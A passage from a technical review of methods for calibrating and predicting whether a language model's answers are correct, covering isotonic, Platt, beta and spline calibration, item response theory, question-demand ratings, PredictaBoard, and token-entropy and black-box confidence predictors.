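2. The step from the second to the third, 1 to 0, goes down. The algorithm merges these two answers into a block and gives both their mean, 0.5.
3. The new block might now be lower than the value before it. It isn't, since 0.5 is above 0.
4. The steps from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 1 do not go down, so the algorithm stops.

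The result is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The check in the third step matters because one merge can force another. With the labels 1, 1, 0, merging the last two gives 0.5, which is below the 1 before it, so all three must be merged, which gives 2/3.

Isotonic regression sets each block's value to the share of its answers that are correct, so it is a form of binning in which the data determine the bin edges. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, prove that its calibration error on the calibration set is zero. This follows from how the map is built, so it isn't evidence that the map will be accurate on new answers. In the 100-answer example, the observed shares rise with the predictions, so isotonic regression leaves them unchanged at 0.80, 0.50 and 0.25.

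Isotonic regression can assign probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 at the ends of its map. If the highest-scoring calibration answer is correct, the top block's value is 1, regardless of the other answers. If the lowest-scoring one is wrong, the bottom block's value is 0. A new answer that gets a probability of 1 and turns out to be wrong has an infinite log loss. Berta, Bach and Jordan avoid this by adding a small constant to the counts in each block, which keeps the values strictly between 0 and 1.

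The Brier score penalises a wrong prediction of 0 or 1 much less than the log loss does, since its maximum per answer is 1. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested 21 kinds of classifier on tabular data and found that isotonic regression improved the Brier score on average but slightly worsened the log loss. A few wrong predictions of 0 or 1 would produce that pattern.

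### Beta and spline calibration

Two other maps are more flexible than Platt scaling but smoother than isotonic regression. Beta calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced, splits the logit into its two halves and gives each a slope of its own:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a₁ ln p − a₂ ln(1 − p) + c

The term with a₂ dominates near p = 1, and the term with a₁ dominates near p = 0, so the map can correct a predictor whose high probabilities are too high but whose low ones are accurate. If a₁ and a₂ are equal, the formula is Platt scaling on the logit. Any logistic regression program can fit the map, with ln p and −ln(1 − p) as the two features.

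Spline calibration, presented in *Spline-Based Probability Calibration* (Lucena, 2018), joins several cubic curves into one smooth curve. The documentation for the accompanying software, ML-Insights' *SplineCalib Class*, describes it as a logistic regression on these pieces, optionally on the log-odds scale. A penalty on roughness keeps the curve from fitting noise in the sample. The regression doesn't force the curve to rise everywhere, so a spline can reverse the order of two answers. Beta calibration can also do this if a₁ or a₂ is negative, though Kull and colleagues never saw this in their experiments.

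### Why an increasing map cannot improve the ranking

Platt scaling with a positive slope and temperature scaling are both strictly increasing maps. They keep the answers in the same order, so AUROC does not change.

Isotonic regression can also give two answers the same value. The five-answer example has six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and the original scores rank five of them properly, for an AUROC of 0.83. The merged block turns the sixth pair into a tie, which counts as half, so AUROC rises to 0.92. Berta, Bach and Jordan show that, on the calibration set, isotonic regression always fills in any dents in the ROC curve, the curve whose area is the AUROC.

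Isotonic regression can tie a correct answer with a wrong one that had a higher score, but it can never rank the correct answer above it. On new answers, ties can also erase distinctions that were right, and scikit-learn's manual recommends Platt's sigmoid to anyone who needs to keep the ranking.

The same limit holds for the Brier score. A map's only input is an answer's score, so it can relabel or merge groups of answers but can't split answers that share a score. Relabelling doesn't change resolution, and merging can't raise it. If a map merged the answers at 0.6 and 0.3 in the 100-answer example, resolution would fall from 0.0475 to 0.04. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues use this fact to evaluate maps. Since no map can improve how well the predictions separate the cases, any improvement in the Brier score must come from better calibration.

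An increasing map can only average over a range where accuracy falls as the score rises. In the earlier example, where the 50 answers with a score of 0.82 were more accurate than the 50 with a score of 0.88, isotonic regression would assign all 100 their overall accuracy, 0.85.

### How much data the maps need

Platt scaling estimates two numbers from the whole calibration set, so each answer helps determine the entire curve. Its estimates are fairly stable in small samples. But the true relation between the score and the probability of a correct answer may not be sigmoid, and more data won't remove the resulting error.

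Isotonic regression can approximate any increasing relation if the calibration set is large enough, but it estimates each value only from the answers in that value's block, so estimates from small blocks can be noisy. For example, if the true accuracy in a block of 25 answers is 0.8, the observed share of correct answers has a standard error of 0.08.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared the two methods in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, and most later advice repeats their findings. They trained ten kinds of classifier on eight problems, with 4,000 training cases each. For nine of the ten, they varied the size of the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases. Platt scaling had the lower squared error when the set had fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases, depending on the classifier. With 1,000 or more cases, isotonic regression was as good or better.

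The better method also depended on the shape of the error. Predictions from boosted trees and support vector machines clustered towards the middle, which Platt scaling corrects well. Naive Bayes, which treats its features as independent, pushed predictions towards 0 and 1, and isotonic regression corrected this better than Platt scaling once there was enough data. Logistic regression was already well calibrated. Neither method helped it much, and both made it worse when the calibration set was small.

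The figure of 1,000 cases, which scikit-learn's manual still gives, is a rule of thumb based on averages over eight problems unrelated to language models, and it comes from comparing only two maps. In *CalArena*, smooth maps generally beat stepwise ones, and isotonic regression did better when its steps were joined with straight lines. A large calibration set is therefore a reason to consider a more flexible map, but not necessarily one with steps. The two-parameter curve is still the safer choice for a few hundred graded answers.

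### Cross-fitting

The calibration set must not contain answers that trained the predictor. A predictor separates its own training answers better than new ones, so a map fitted to those answers will give new ones probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. In the extreme case described by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, the predictor ranks every correct training answer above every wrong one, and Platt's curve becomes a jump from 0 to 1.

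Platt scaling has no effect on a plain logistic predictor when it is fitted on the same answers the predictor was trained on. Multiplying the predictor's logit by a slope and adding an intercept gives another weighted sum of the same features, and training has already found the weighted sum with the lowest log loss on those answers. The best slope is therefore 1 and the best intercept is 0, however badly the predictor overfits.

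Holding out a separate calibration set solves this but leaves fewer answers for training. Manokhin and Grønhaug note that their comparison can't fully separate the effect of a calibration map from that of the smaller training set.

Cross-fitting makes better use of scarce labels. With 1,000 graded answers, it works as follows:

1. Divide the answers into five parts of 200, keeping all answers to the same question together.
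2. Train a predictor on four of the parts and use it to score the fifth.
3. Repeat this until each part has been left out once. Every answer now has a score from a predictor that did not train on it.
4. Fit one recalibration map to all 1,000 scores.
5. Train the final predictor on all 1,000 answers and apply the map to its output.

The map is then fitted to 1,000 answers instead of 200. This creates a small mismatch, because the map corrects the errors of predictors trained on 800 answers, while the final predictor is trained on 1,000. scikit-learn can also avoid this mismatch by fitting a separate map for each of the five predictors and averaging the five calibrated probabilities, but this takes more compute for every new answer. With either method, measuring calibration requires answers that neither the predictors nor the maps have used.

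### When a logistic predictor still needs Platt scaling

Fitting a second logistic regression to the output of the first is often redundant when the features suit the model and the training answers resemble the new ones, because the first already minimises the log loss. The second may still help, for example if the first was regularised.

To limit overfitting, regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, usually λ times the sum of their squares. A strong penalty shrinks the weights and brings the predictions closer together than the data warrant. Platt scaling with a slope above 1 spreads the predictions out again.

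Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, give this as a reason for adding Platt scaling to a small logistic model. Their system runs hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem in parallel, takes a majority vote and stops early once the leading answer looks safe. The logistic model doesn't predict correctness. It estimates the probability that an attempt will still change its answer, using five features:

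- how many tokens the attempt has produced
- its confidence in its current answer
- how often the answer has changed so far
- how long it has stayed the same
- whether confidence is rising or falling

For each problem, the model trains on about 430 examples from 16 completed attempts.

In Chen and colleagues' formula, the penalty pulls predictions towards the base rate, although they write that it "shrinks predictions toward 0.5" and that Platt scaling can undo this. The penalty covers the five weights but not the intercept, so if it shrank all five weights to zero, every prediction would equal the share of training examples in which the answer changed, which need not be 0.5. The penalty is also very weak, because λ is only 0.01 and the loss is summed over 430 examples. It should shrink the weights by less than one percent unless answer changes are very rare or the features separate the two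 outcomes almost perfectly.

The more serious weakness is that they fit the Platt step to the model's own training predictions. On those predictions, the step can undo the penalty's effect, which gives a slope slightly above 1, but it can't detect overfitting, which would require a slope below 1. Overfitting is a real possibility because the 430 examples come from only 16 attempts, with about 27 related examples from each. The whole system still works well, with token savings within one to four percentage points of a version that was given in advance which attempts' answers would change. That comparison doesn't isolate the Platt step, which may have contributed almost nothing.

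Class weights distort the predictions far more. Developers sometimes give the rarer label more weight in training so that it has enough influence on the predictor. If 80% of answers are correct and each wrong answer counts four times, the predictor learns odds of correctness that are four times too low. An answer with a true probability of 0.9 gets 0.69. Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept of ln 4, or 1.39, corrects this completely if the predictor is otherwise right. Tabacof and Costabello instead used weights to improve calibration on datasets without genuine negative examples. They proposed generating artificial negatives and weighting the two classes to match a base rate. The user has to supply that rate because, as they note, no method can calibrate a model without one.

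Missing features are harder to fix. A predictor with no feature for a question's subject might give 0.8 to a set of answers, half about law and half about medicine, when 90% of the law answers and 70% of the medicine answers are correct. Overall, 80% of the answers are correct, so the predictions are calibrated and Platt scaling does not change them. A calibration map can correct only errors that depend on the score, such as those that arise when a feature's effect levels off at high values but the model treats it as linear.

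The remaining reason is new data. A better target model might raise the base rate from 74% to 85% while the scores of correct answers and of wrong answers each keep their old distribution. By the formula from Bayes' rule, the slope then stays the same and the intercept should rise by ln(0.85/0.15) − ln(0.74/0.26), or 0.69. If the new model also assigns higher token probabilities to its wrong answers, those distributions change too, and the old slope is no longer right.

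## Experiments that predict correctness from the question alone

A question-only predictor has no access to the target model's answer or token probabilities, so it can only estimate how hard the question is for that model. This requires a numerical measure of difficulty.

### Measures of difficulty

The simplest measure is the share of other models that fail the question. It requires no new model runs if someone has already published many models' results on the same benchmark, but no such results exist for a user's new question.

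A predictor can use text embeddings for any question. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A predictor fitted to embeddings learns which kinds of questions the target model tends to get wrong. But embeddings mostly reflect a question's topic, which is only indirectly related to its difficulty.

A more direct method is to have a person or a language model read the question and score what answering it requires, such as the amount of reasoning or the level of specialised knowledge.

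Difficulty also depends on who is answering and on what counts as success. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes a question's difficulty for humans from a model's expected success rate on it, which is the share of the model's answers that would be correct if it answered the question many times. A model with an expected success rate of 0.5 has a 50% chance of succeeding in a single attempt, but a 94% chance if one correct answer in four independent attempts is enough.

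### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory for human tests. It places the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers on the same scale:

P(correct) = sigmoid(a × (ability − difficulty))

The sigmoid is the curve used in logistic regression, and the parameter a sets how steeply the chance of success falls as difficulty rises. With a = 1 and a difficulty of 1, a model has a 0.27 chance of answering correctly if its ability is 0 and a 0.50 chance if its ability is 1.

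*What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) uses the simplest version, the Rasch model, in which a is always 1. It starts from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each language model and a column for each question, and estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. If every model has answered every question, the Rasch difficulties rank the questions in the same order as the share of models that failed them. The formula also puts the difficulties on a scale where each additional unit lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.

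Multiplying out the bracket shows what happens when the target model improves:

logit = a × ability − a × difficulty

For a single target model, ability is constant, so this is a logistic predictor with one feature, difficulty. The weight on difficulty is −a and the intercept is a × ability. If an update raises the model's ability by one unit, the intercept rises by a and the weight stays the same.

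| Difficulty | P(correct) at ability 0 | P(correct) at ability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The log-odds rise by 1 in every row, but the probability changes most for questions of medium difficulty. A predictor fitted to the old model would underestimate the probability in every row, and Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 1 would fully correct it.

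Real updates may not follow this pattern. Some versions of the theory give each question its own value of a, so the same gain in ability moves some questions' log-odds more than others. Multiple-choice tests often need a guessing parameter, which sets a minimum chance of success. With a minimum of 0.25, the chance of success on the question at difficulty 1 goes from 0.45 to 0.625, a rise of only 0.70 in the log-odds. A single ability can't represent a new model that is better at mathematics but no better at history, or one that fails questions its predecessor answered correctly.

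A practical predictor also has to handle new questions, for which item response theory has no difficulty estimate. The estimates it does have depend on which models are in the table. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* argues that this dependence is a bigger problem for AI than for people, because the population of models changes with every generation.

### Rating what a question demands

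The same study avoids both problems by rating each question against fixed written scales. Eleven scales describe cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, and five describe areas of knowledge. Two more measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Levels run from 0 to 5+, and on the knowledge scales they correspond roughly to elementary through graduate school. A puzzle about where someone with a false belief will look for a marble might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. The nineteenth feature is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

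In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, giving 289,944 ratings in total. Five people also rated samples of the questions and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 count as good agreement.

Fifteen language models, from the early Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1, then answered all the questions, and the researchers fitted a separate predictor to each model's results. Their main predictor was a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees. Each tree sorts questions by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. They compared it with two other predictors, a random forest trained on averaged word embeddings and the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on the text of the questions.

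The table gives the AUROC, then the ECE, each averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. "Familiar tasks" means the test questions came from the same tasks as the training questions.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 features, random forest | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.747 / 0.037 |
| 19 features, logistic regression | 0.801 / 0.020 | 0.781 / 0.032 | 0.710 / 0.059 |
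| Unusualness, time and guessing only, random forest | 0.742 / 0.006 | 0.701 / 0.045 | 0.644 / 0.089 |
| Word embeddings, random forest | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.480 / 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings matched the fine-tuned Llama at ranking and were better calibrated. A recalibration map might have closed much of the calibration gap, but it would not have reduced Llama's training time. Once the ratings existed, the random forest took 4 seconds to train for each target model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama.

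Logistic regression had a slightly lower AUROC than the random forest. It adds up the weighted demands, so a low demand for one ability can offset an impossible demand for another. A random forest can learn that the language model will fail if even one demand exceeds its ability.

The predictor in the third row used only how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how easy it is to guess, and it reached an AUROC of 0.74. Much of what makes these questions predictable therefore has little to do with the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to test. This predictor also had the lowest ECE in the table on familiar tasks, although it ranked the answers worst.

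### Unseen tasks and benchmarks

When the researchers held out entire benchmarks, the AUROC of the word embeddings fell from 0.81 to 0.48, and for GPT-4o it was only 0.40. The predictor had probably learned to recognise each benchmark and its typical accuracy, which doesn't help with a new benchmark. Holding out whole benchmarks could also push the AUROC below 0.5. Leaving out a hard benchmark raises the base rate of correct answers in the remaining data, so the predictor gives higher probabilities to the questions that the model tends to fail. Pooling the predictions for all held-out benchmarks then partly reverses the ranking.

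The ratings held up much better, but not equally well for every model. With the random forest, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. With logistic regression, it fell to 0.61 for o1. The study attributes the drop partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models. Since o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, a stronger model would give the predictor even fewer failures to learn from. The study proposes adding a second set of scales, from 5 to 10, for questions that now get the top rating.

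The question set was also unusually clean. The researchers removed about 16% of the original questions because GPT-4o gave them the lowest score for clarity, objectivity or the accuracy of their reference answers. They later removed about 12% of the rest because two grading models did not clearly agree on GPT-4o's answers. Users of a deployed system will also ask ambiguous questions, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. However, the researchers point out that errors in the remaining grades and ratings make the predictors look worse than they are.

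The study also uses the ratings to compare models, defining a model's ability on each scale as roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were clearly better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Replacing an ordinary chat model with a reasoning model of similar size would therefore shift the log-odds of a correct answer by different amounts on different questions, so a new intercept would correct the predictions only on average.

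These figures come from the 2025 preprint. *Nature* published a later version in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. All 15 models are now from earlier generations. DiagnosticIQ uses question features to predict the correctness of a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, but only in industrial maintenance.

### Describing a new model by 100 results

Fitting a predictor to a new model usually takes thousands of that model's graded answers. *100 instances is all you need* reduces this to about 100 by using the results of older models:

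1. Several older models answer a large set of questions.
2. The researchers choose about 100 of these as a reference set.
3. They train one predictor on every combination of an older model and a question. Its inputs are features of the question and the model's 100 right-or-wrong results on the reference set.
4. A new model answers only the reference questions. The predictor combines those results with the features of any other question to estimate the new model's chance of success.

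One experiment used 37,529 questions from 22 reasoning datasets. The researchers trained the predictor on eight OpenAI models, up to and including GPT-3.5, and tested it on four versions of GPT-4. Another experiment used 4,285 questions from the HELM-Lite benchmark, with 18 models for training and eight Claude and Llama models for testing. The test models therefore differed substantially from the training models.

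On questions similar to the training questions, the shared predictor was only slightly worse at ranking the new models' successes than predictors fitted to each new model's full results, which covered about 26,000 questions in the larger experiment. Performance levelled off at about 100 reference questions, and choosing them at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods. The shared predictor nearly always matched or beat simpler predictors that used only the older models' results or only the new model's results on the 100 reference questions.

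The shared predictor failed on new kinds of questions. When the researchers held out a whole category, such as arithmetic or questions about causes, performance generally dropped and no method was consistently best. A simpler predictor beat the shared one in several of these tests. Even predictors fitted to a new model's full results did poorly on some of the held-out data, so a larger reference set would probably not have solved the problem.

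The 100 results are useful only if the predictor can relate them to the new question. In a plain logistic regression, they would add the same amount to the logit of every question, just as ability does in item response theory. The regression could capture that one model is better overall than another, but not that a model is good at arithmetic and bad at causal reasoning. For some of its logistic predictors, the study multiplies each reference result by the similarity between its question and the new one. It also uses XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, which can find such combinations by itself.

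The study measures performance only by AUROC, so the results don't show whether the predicted probabilities were right for the new models. The 100 graded answers could provide a rough check of those probabilities. If the new model gets 80% of such questions right, its accuracy measured on 100 answers has a standard error of four percentage points.

### PredictaBoard

Many of the same researchers later built *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for question-only predictors. They collected the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. For each model they fitted 12 predictors, for a total of 492 model-predictor pairs, by combining four ways of turning text into numbers with three kinds of classifier, two of which were logistic regressions. They trained the predictors on part of the 11,383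 MMLU-Pro questions and tested them on another part, then on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

Most predictors were close to useless. On MMLU-Pro, only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. The best predictors reached about 0.15 on Winkler's score, which resembles the Brier skill score. For the least accurate models, no predictor beat a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy, and richer text features made the scores worse, which suggests overfitting.

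Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured coverage, here the largest share of questions that a system can accept while keeping its error rate below a chosen limit. The best model was wrong on 25% of questions, so meeting a 20% limit required only a modest ability to spot failures, and the best pairs still accepted many questions. Coverage fell sharply at limits of 10% and 5%, and was close to zero for every pair at stricter limits.

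Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, especially for calibration. The pairs with the highest coverage on MMLU-Pro were not the best here, so success on familiar questions was a poor guide to which predictor would transfer.

The individual mistakes show what the predictors had learned. Pacchiardi and colleagues examined a logistic predictor that used OpenAI's text embeddings to predict whether GPT-4o would answer correctly. Of the questions GPT-4o got right, the ones with the lowest predicted probabilities were very long, and many were about law or engineering. For example, the predictor gave GPT-4o a 0.35 chance on a question about a shop owner who took large sums of cash to Canada without declaring them. The wrong answers with the highest predicted probabilities were to short questions, many of which looked easy.

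### When a good score only reflects the topic

The demand-scale study reached an AUROC of 0.84 using ratings, while PredictaBoard reached at most about 0.7 using embeddings. This gap is more likely to come mainly from the questions than from the features. The demand-scale study pooled 20 benchmarks that varied widely in difficulty, while PredictaBoard trained and tested within a single benchmark. Even averaged word embeddings, a fairly crude feature, reached 0.81 on familiar tasks in the demand-scale study.

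Pooling questions from different topics can give a predictor a good score even if it can't tell which questions within a topic the model will answer correctly. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 history questions and 50 of 100 chemistry questions. A predictor that uses only the topic assigns 0.9 to every history question and 0.5 to every chemistry question. Its ECE is 0, its Brier score is 0.17 and its AUROC is 0.74, but its AUROC within each topic is 0.5.

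Such a predictor can still be useful for sending chemistry questions to a better model, but it can't identify which of them need one. Its probabilities will also be wrong if an update improves the model only at chemistry. Reporting the AUROC separately for each topic would reveal the weakness. Holding out whole benchmarks is a partial check. The predictor that used demand ratings still had an AUROC of 0.75 on held-out benchmarks, so it relied on more than the typical accuracy of each benchmark.

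### One probability for every answer

A question-only predictor can't distinguish between attempts at the same question, so even a perfect estimate of difficulty can leave some error. If the target model's expected success rate on a question is s, the predictor's expected Brier score on that question can't be lower than s(1 − s), however good its ratings or embeddings are. This minimum is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time and 0 for one it always gets right or always gets wrong.

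The experiments above do not measure how much less accurate a predictor is when it doesn't use the model's answer. They grade one answer per question, and the demand-scale and 100-question studies ran most or all of their models at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from generation. A predictor that does well under these conditions may do worse when the same model answers with more randomness. Xiao and colleagues compared text-based predictors given both the question and the answer with ones given only the question.

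## Experiments with token probabilities and repeated answers

A predictor that runs after the target model has answered can distinguish between two attempts at the same question. It can use the token probabilities that the target model computed while generating each attempt, which requires no further calls. If an interface doesn't return these probabilities, the user can ask the model the question again, in the same or different words, and measure how much the answers vary.

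### The probability of a multiple-choice letter

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case, since one token contains the whole answer. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) gave 14 chat models up to 6,000 questions from each of five datasets. Using two wordings of the instructions, they ran almost 600,000 prompts. At each step, a language model computes a raw score for every possible token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The models always generated the most likely token, so the probability of the answer letter was the highest softmax probability at that step.

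Most of the models were overconfident, but the probabilities from the more accurate ones still separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which got 29% of the questions right, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, which got 87% right. Across the 14 models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with AUROC. Its correlation with calibration error was −0.21, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

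A recalibration map could correct the overconfidence of the more accurate models, but it couldn't help Falcon 7B much, because that model's probabilities barely separate its correct answers from its wrong ones.

Plaut and colleagues conclude that, under current training methods, better models will have probabilities that better predict correctness but aren't better calibrated. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. With 14 models, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation between accuracy and AUROC runs from about 0.54 to 0.94. The interval for the correlation between accuracy and calibration error runs from −0.67 to 0.36, so better models could still tend to be moderately better calibrated. Both intervals are probably too narrow, since several of the models belong to the same families. Models with the same accuracy can also have different AUROCs. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo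 both got 67% of the questions right, but their AUROCs were 0.60 and 0.76.

The average AUROC also varied by dataset. It was 0.58 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and 0.68 on HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning. The models' average accuracy was almost the same on both, at 59% and 58%. A curve fitted to token probabilities on one dataset may therefore be too steep or too shallow for another, even if the base rate doesn't change.

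Plaut and colleagues used 20 labelled questions to choose a probability threshold below which the system would abstain. They awarded 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −2 for a wrong answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions rose from 1.7 to 27.0, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. The weakest models gained most, but only because they abstained on nearly everything. Falcon 7B went from −112.9 to −2.7, still below the 0 it would have scored by never answering. Choosing a threshold requires only a usable ranking of answers, so 20 labels are more useful for this than for fitting a calibrated probability.

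### Entropy over a whole answer

A worked solution to a mathematics problem has hundreds of tokens, and the predictor has to summarise all their probabilities in a few numbers. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, start with the entropy at each token. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A log-probability depends only on the token that the model generated, while entropy also depends on the alternatives. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11. If they have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is 1.09. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro sum over the 20 most likely tokens, the maximum that commercial interfaces returned, so their entropy values leave out all other tokens.

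They then reduce the sequence of entropies to 17 features per answer:

- the mean, standard deviation and maximum
- five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th
- skewness and kurtosis, which describe the shape of the distribution
- the sum over all tokens
- six standard measures based on the generated tokens' log-probabilities, such as their sum, their average and the lowest single token probability

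Three of the last six features are transformations of the average log-probability, and two are transformations of the lowest token probability. The features within each group rank the answers identically, so the six features provide less information than six separate measurements would.

The experiment covered nine open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten benchmarks in mathematics and science. A language model graded the final answers and agreed with a human check in 97% of 300 cases. For each target model, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained predictors on every combination of one to four benchmarks, 385 in total, and tested each predictor on the remaining benchmarks.

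### Estimating accuracy without new labels

The aim was to estimate the target model's accuracy on a new kind of question, not to judge single answers, by averaging the predicted probability of being correct over a batch of unlabelled answers. A company could do this every week for each type of customer request, using labels only to fit the predictor. Overestimates and underestimates for single answers can cancel out in the average, so the estimate can be good even if the predictor can't rank the answers. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct. A predictor that assigns 0.7 to every answer has an AUROC of 0.5 but estimates the accuracy exactly. One that assigns 0.9 to the correct answers and 0.8 to the wrong ones ranks them perfectly but estimates the accuracy as 0.87.

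A new type of question can easily cause errors that all go in the same direction and so don't cancel. Answers with the same entropy may be correct 80% of the time in school arithmetic and 50% of the time in materials science. A predictor trained only on arithmetic would then overestimate the accuracy on every batch of materials science questions, however large.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro chose one training set in advance to span a wide range of difficulty, combining grade-school word problems from GSM8K with competition problems from OlympiadBench. Their default predictor was a random forest that used ten of the 17 features, all statistics of the entropy distribution. The table gives its mean absolute error on the other eight benchmarks, alongside the errors of two single-feature logistic regressions. Negative log-likelihood is the log-probability with its sign reversed, so higher values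 mean less likely text.

| Target model | Ten entropy features | Summed negative log-likelihood | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
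| Qwen3 8B | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Median | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

An error of 0.03 would be small enough for many kinds of monitoring, but with an error of 0.15, a true accuracy of 80% could appear as 65% or 95%. The default predictor was better at ordering the benchmarks by accuracy, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 for every model except Qwen3 8B, where it was 0.76. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro therefore recommend using the estimates mainly to decide which types of request to inspect or label first.

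The choice of training benchmarks affected the error more than any other factor tested. The median error was between 0.20 and 0.27 with a single training benchmark, depending on the target model, and between 0.06 and 0.16 with four. The best pair of benchmarks, GSM8K and OlympiadBench, had a median error of 0.087, about the same as the best set of four (0.086). The worst pair had a median error of 0.26 and consisted of two hard benchmarks on which the models averaged 14% accuracy. A predictor trained on data with few correct answers probably underestimates the probability of a correct answer on easier questions.

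The design of the predictor mattered much less. Across all training sets, the median error was 0.11 for random forests, 0.13 for logistic regression and 0.15 for small neural networks. Using all 17 features gave a slightly higher error (0.14) than using the summed entropy alone (0.13). Isotonic regression did not change the median error, perhaps because it was fitted to the training benchmarks and corrects the errors found there, while most of the remaining error probably came from the change of benchmark.

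More training data didn't solve the problem for every model. When Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained on nine benchmarks and tested on the tenth, the median error for GPT-OSS 20B was 0.20, although the predictor ranked the benchmarks almost perfectly. The unlabelled answers would not have revealed an error of that size. The experiment also covered only small models and questions with checkable answers, so it doesn't show how well the method works on the largest models or on open-ended writing.

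### Why the sum beat the average

Summed negative log-likelihood had about half the median error of average negative log-likelihood, although both use the same token probabilities. The difference was clearest for GPT-OSS 20B on GSM8K, where the sum had an AUROC of 0.79 and the average had 0.33, well below chance. When a correct answer was paired with a wrong one, the wrong one had the higher average token probability two thirds of the time. On MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.91 for the sum and 0.41 for the average.

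The sum is the average multiplied by the number of tokens, so length is the likely explanation. Suppose a correct solution has 200 tokens and an average negative log-likelihood of 0.30, and a wrong one has 1,500 tokens and an average of 0.20. The wrong solution looks better by the average, but the correct one looks better by the sum, which is 60 for the correct solution and 300 for the wrong one.

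Wrong solutions may be longer because hard problems take more steps and because a model that is stuck may repeat itself, which adds highly predictable tokens and lowers the average. The experiment also limited answers to 2,048 tokens. Solutions that reached this limit often had no final answer to grade, so some of the longest were probably wrong only because they were unfinished. Since the number of tokens is not one of the 17 features, the results don't show how much of the sum's predictive power comes from length alone.

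If the predictor relies heavily on solution length, it will be sensitive to changes in the target model's style. For example, a hypothetical predictor with a logit of 2 − 0.02 × the summed negative log-likelihood gives a solution with a sum of 100 a 0.50 probability of being correct. If an update halves the length of the solutions without changing their accuracy or average token probability, the sum falls to 50 and the predicted probability rises to 0.73. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro warn that merely instructing a model to write shorter solutions can shift the entropy features in this way.

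Averaging over every token mixes the few that state the answer with many that are only phrasing, so some predictors isolate the answer. A feature's scale also affects the accuracy estimates. The average log-likelihood and its exponential rank answers identically, but they gave different estimates after Platt scaling because the sigmoid fits one scale better than the other.

### Changing the prompt and comparing the answers

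A predictor doesn't need token probabilities if it can measure how stable the target model's answers are. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, do this in six ways. Their work, mostly done at IBM, extends the idea of asking the same question repeatedly:

- generate several answers to the unchanged prompt, using different decoding methods
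- paraphrase the prompt by translating it into French and back
- move sentences that contain names to other positions
- repeat a sentence that contains a name
- remove common words such as "the" and "to"
- split one answer into two parts and check whether they contradict each other

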